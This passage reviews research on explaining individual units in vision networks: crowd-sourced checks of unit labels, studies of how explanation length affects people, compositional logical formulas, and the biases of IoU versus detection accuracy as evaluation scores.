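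Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to estimate the correlation between a unit's activations and the presence of the concept across all pictures, not just those that activate the unit most. They cut the cost in two ways. First, they used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a phrase fits a picture, to help choose which pictures to show raters. Pictures that activated the unit and seemed to show the concept were the most likely to be chosen, and the calculation corrected for this uneven sampling. Second, they combined the raters' answers using Bayes' rule, which accounts for how common the concept is. If 1% of pictures show a concept and two raters with a 13% error rate both say that a picture shows it, the probability that they are right is only 31%. Checking a label with two raters and 90 pictures cost 72 cents.

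They used this procedure to compare five ways of describing units in a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, with 100 units from each network and one description per unit. The best method had an average correlation of 0.19, and the others had between 0.12 and 0.16. Two methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because those methods use only the highest activations and produce descriptions that are too specific.

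SigLIP also affected the results. One version of the calculation replaces the fixed 1% with SigLIP's estimate, and when that estimate is 0.1%, yes answers from two raters raise it to only 4%. The winning method also uses SigLIP to find its descriptions, which could have given it an unfair advantage. But it also came first with the fixed 1%, so any such advantage is unlikely to explain its lead.

Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge. A unit labelled "dog" could then be rated higher than a unit labelled with a particular breed, even if both labels fit equally well, because more raters can recognise a dog than identify its breed.

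### Eight, sixteen or thirty-two concepts

Explanations of a network's decisions often involve many concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well people cope with such explanations in a study of 125 crowd workers. Each participant saw a photograph and a list of concepts, and ticked those present in the photograph. The screen also showed explanations for four scene classes. Each explanation was a weighted sum of concepts, and its score for the photograph changed as the participant ticked boxes. The participant then chose the class they thought the network had predicted.

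Three groups saw lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth saw ten example pictures for each class instead. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, in percentage points.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Share of the concepts present that people ticked | 71.7% ± 27.7 | 61.0% ± 28.5 | 56.8% ± 24.9 | – |
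| Accuracy in predicting the network's output | 64.8% ± 23.9 | 63.2% ± 26.9 | 63.6% ± 22.2 | 60.0% ± 30.2 |

People with longer lists took more time and missed more concepts. If the standard deviations are across participants, the drop in recall from 8 to 32 concepts is about 2.3 times its standard error, so it is probably real. The drops from 8 to 16 and from 16 to 32 are too small to be reliable on their own.

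The fall may not be due to list length alone, because the longer explanations add concepts that could be smaller or harder to recognise than the first eight. Haste is a less likely cause, since participants spent about 1.2 seconds on each additional concept at both steps. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher could put the same eight concepts into lists of 8, 16 and 32 and compare how often people find them.

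Accuracy in predicting the network's output did not fall as explanations got longer. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated each prediction from the boxes a participant ticked, taking the class with the highest resulting score, rather than using the participant's own final choice. The study included only photographs for which the correct concepts lead to the network's actual output, so anyone who ticked every box correctly would have scored 100%, and every wrong prediction came from errors in recognising concepts.

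This selection hides the main advantage of long explanations, that they reproduce the network's output for more photographs. It also favours concepts over example pictures. Even so, the concept groups did at most five points better than the group with examples, which is less than the standard error of the difference.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation should have no more than 32 concepts. The support for this limit comes from the fall in recall and from a separate question about preferences. Accuracy doesn't support it, because accuracy was the same at every length and nobody had to recognise concepts from a list longer than 32. For the preference question, participants saw how often explanations of different sizes reproduced the network's output and chose the one they liked best. Of the participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64.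 These answers would support a limit of 16 almost as well, because nearly three quarters chose 16 or fewer.

Other users might also have different preferences. The participants rated their own knowledge of machine learning at 2.5 out of 5 on average, and Ramaswamy and colleagues note that developers looking for a fault in a network might accept a longer explanation if it is more accurate.

The limit also applies to the number of concepts a person has to judge in an explanation, not to the size of Network Dissection's vocabulary, although Ramaswamy and colleagues compare it with the 1,197 concepts in Broden. Someone who checks a unit labelled "bed" has to judge one concept, no matter how many others the method tested.

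### Other evidence on length

Earlier experiments varied the length of explanations more systematically, though with written rules instead of pictures. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people rules that supposedly predicted which foods or medicines would suit an invented alien, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A rule might link "rainy and grumpy or calm" to dairy products. Participants used the rules to make a recommendation, check one, or work out whether a change in the alien's situation would affect the recommendation.

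New concepts defined within the rules affected people's performance more than repeated terms did, in all tasks and for both foods and medicines. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018), an earlier study in the same line of work, found that longer explanations slowed people down and made them less satisfied but affected their accuracy much less. Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants were also slower with longer lists but no less accurate at predicting the network's output.

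The 2018 study also found that people took longer when the rules gave a recurring combination of conditions its own name than when the rules spelled it out each time. The names were new to the participants, who had to look up what they meant, so the result may not apply to everyday words. "Sports field" is probably easier to use than "pitch OR tennis court OR baseball field", because people already know what it means.

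### Logical formulas for single units

When no single label fits a unit, a formula can combine several. Mu and Andreas (2020) extended Network Dissection this way in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. Their search starts with the single concepts that have the highest IoU for a unit. It then combines each with other concepts using AND, OR or NOT, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats this up to a chosen length. They applied it to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes.

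Network Dissection labels one of these units "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The best three-concept formula has an IoU of 0.12, and the best ten-concept formula has an IoU of 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes pitches and several kinds of sports court but excludes football fields. The unit apparently responds to sports fields in general, for which the dataset has no suitable label. OR can combine labels that are too narrow into a broader category, and AND NOT can narrow a category that is too broad, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

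Over all 512 units, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Mu and Andreas also report that the descriptions became more specific to each unit. With single concepts, each label applied to 2.6 units on average, and "pool table" applied to 15. With three concepts, 97% of the formulas belonged to only one unit. But several billion formulas can be built from three of the dataset's 1,105 concepts, so few units would share one even if they did very similar things.

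Mu and Andreas then read the ten-concept formulas for 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 88 units (69%) had learned a meaningful combination, while the other 40 (31%) responded to at least some unrelated things. Of the 88, 50 had formulas whose concepts were clearly related in meaning, such as different kinds of towers. Another 10 responded to a narrower version of a labelled concept. The remaining 28 had formulas such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which they interpret as vertical rails, a concept Broden has no label for.

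The interpretation of those 28 units depends heavily on the reader. People are good at finding something that cradles, buses and fire escapes have in common, and they might also find a link between three random objects. A fairer test would mix the real formulas with formulas for rotated units, hide which is which, and ask independent raters to judge them all. Researchers could also test the idea about rails directly by showing the unit photographs of fences and banisters and recording whether it responds.

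Mu and Andreas tested a few formulas by editing pictures. One unit, whose formula is "water that isn't blue", contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole". When they made the water in a picture blue, several networks classified it as "grotto" instead. A person can check a prediction like this without assessing every concept in the formula. However, they picked the examples by hand, and some edits that pasted in an object worked only at certain sizes and positions.

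### Why longer formulas score higher

The rise in IoU is a weaker result than it looks. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) point out in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* that the search maximises the same score that researchers then use to evaluate the formulas. The search also keeps its best shorter formulas, so letting it add another concept can't lower the highest IoU.

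The formula for IoU shows how easily it rises. If the current IoU is J, adding a concept with OR increases it whenever

share of the added pixels on which the unit is active > J ÷ (1 + J)

At an IoU of 0.05, adding a concept's pixels to the label raises the score if the unit is active on more than 4.8% of them. The unit is active on 0.5% of all pixels, so a concept on which it is active about ten times as often as usual will qualify, even if the unit is inactive on more than 95% of that concept's pixels. Excluding pixels with AND NOT raises the score if the unit is active on less than 4.8% of them. With over a thousand concepts to choose from, the search will nearly always find one that meets either condition.

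Makinwa and colleagues proposed detection accuracy as an alternative:

detection accuracy = pictures in which the unit's active region touches the concept ÷ pictures that contain the concept

They compared single concepts with three-concept formulas in four networks. In ResNet-18, the formula had the higher IoU for 99.8% of the units. It had the higher detection accuracy for only 43%, while the single concept did for 56%.

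Detection accuracy is also biased, but toward shorter formulas, whereas IoU is biased toward longer ones. Suppose a unit's active region touches the bullring in 30 of 50 pictures of bullrings (60%) and the pitch in 20 of 100 pictures of pitches (20%), and no picture shows both. For "bullring OR pitch", the detection accuracy is 50 out of 150, or 33%. When two concepts never appear together, joining them with OR can't raise detection accuracy above that of the better one. A gain in detection accuracy from a longer formula is therefore more informative than a gain in IoU, and a fall is weak evidence against the formula.

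Detection accuracy is also a version of the share of a concept's inputs that activate the unit, a measure that often failed the missing-labels test. It would be 100% for both "dog" and "pet" in the six-animal example. Like IoU, it favours scene labels, whose masks cover the whole picture.

Makinwa and colleagues argue for their measure partly because it correlates better with the network's accuracy on the pictures involved. This is a doubtful standard, because an accurate description of a unit can reveal that the unit does something unhelpful. Mu and Andreas found such units in a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The better a formula described a neuron, the less accurate the network was when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60), because many of the well-described neurons responded to misleading shortcuts such as the word "nobody".

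When Makinwa and colleagues used detection accuracy to choose the formula, 438 of the 512 units got a single concept, and both IoU and detection accuracy became less closely related to the network's accuracy. Detection accuracy worked better as a rule for when to stop adding concepts. With that rule, 245 units kept a single concept and the others got formulas of various lengths. For 179 of the 245, Makinwa and colleagues considered the single concept a good summary of the longer formula the ordinary search would have produced.

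Longer descriptions can also do better on measures that don't favour them by design. Before their crowd-sourced study, Oikarinen and colleagues ran an automatic comparison in which one method described units of ResNet-50 as weighted sums of concepts. Its correlation with the units' activations was 0.18 with one concept and 0.29 with an average of 4.4. But length alone doesn't ensure a higher correlation. Another method used 15 concepts per unit and reached only 0.15, less than the best single-concept method (0.24).

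The crowd-sourced study left out the longer descriptions because raters would have had to judge each concept separately. Errors also build up quickly as concepts are added. If a formula joins ten concepts with OR and a rater is wrong about each one 13% of the time, a picture that shows none of them has a 75% chance of being counted as a match. With three concepts, the chance is 34%.

### When the better label is harder to confirm

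A finer label avoids long formulas, but it has its own drawbacks. In an invented example, a unit is active in 400 of 10,000 pictures. Of those 400, 300 show potted plants, 50 show other plants and 50 show no plants. The raters make random errors 13% of the time.

| | Plant | Potted plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures that show it | 2,000 | 400 |
| Share of the unit's active pictures that show it | 88% | 75% |
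| IoU with correct annotations, counted in pictures | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Share of a rater's "yes" answers that are right | 63% | 22% |
| IoU with one rater's annotations, counted in pictures | 0.11 | 0.16 |

"Potted plant" describes the unit much better than "plant", with an IoU three and a half times as high. But someone who looks only at the unit's active pictures would prefer "plant", because it fits more of them. If the annotations come from a single error-prone rater, the finer label loses most of its advantage. A classifier would also have only a fifth as many examples of potted plants to learn from, and it would have to tell them apart from other plants.

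A researcher can make the finer label easier to check by choosing how many pictures of each kind to show. If raters saw 50 pictures of potted plants, 50 of other plants and 50 without plants, in random order, and made errors at the same rate, 77% of their "yes" answers for "potted plant" would be right, compared with 22% for the whole collection. The researcher can then compare the unit's activations for potted plants and for other plants, which directly tests whether the narrower label is justified. To estimate the IoU for the full collection from such a sample, the researcher has to weight each picture to correct for how often its kind was chosen, as Oikarinen and colleagues did.
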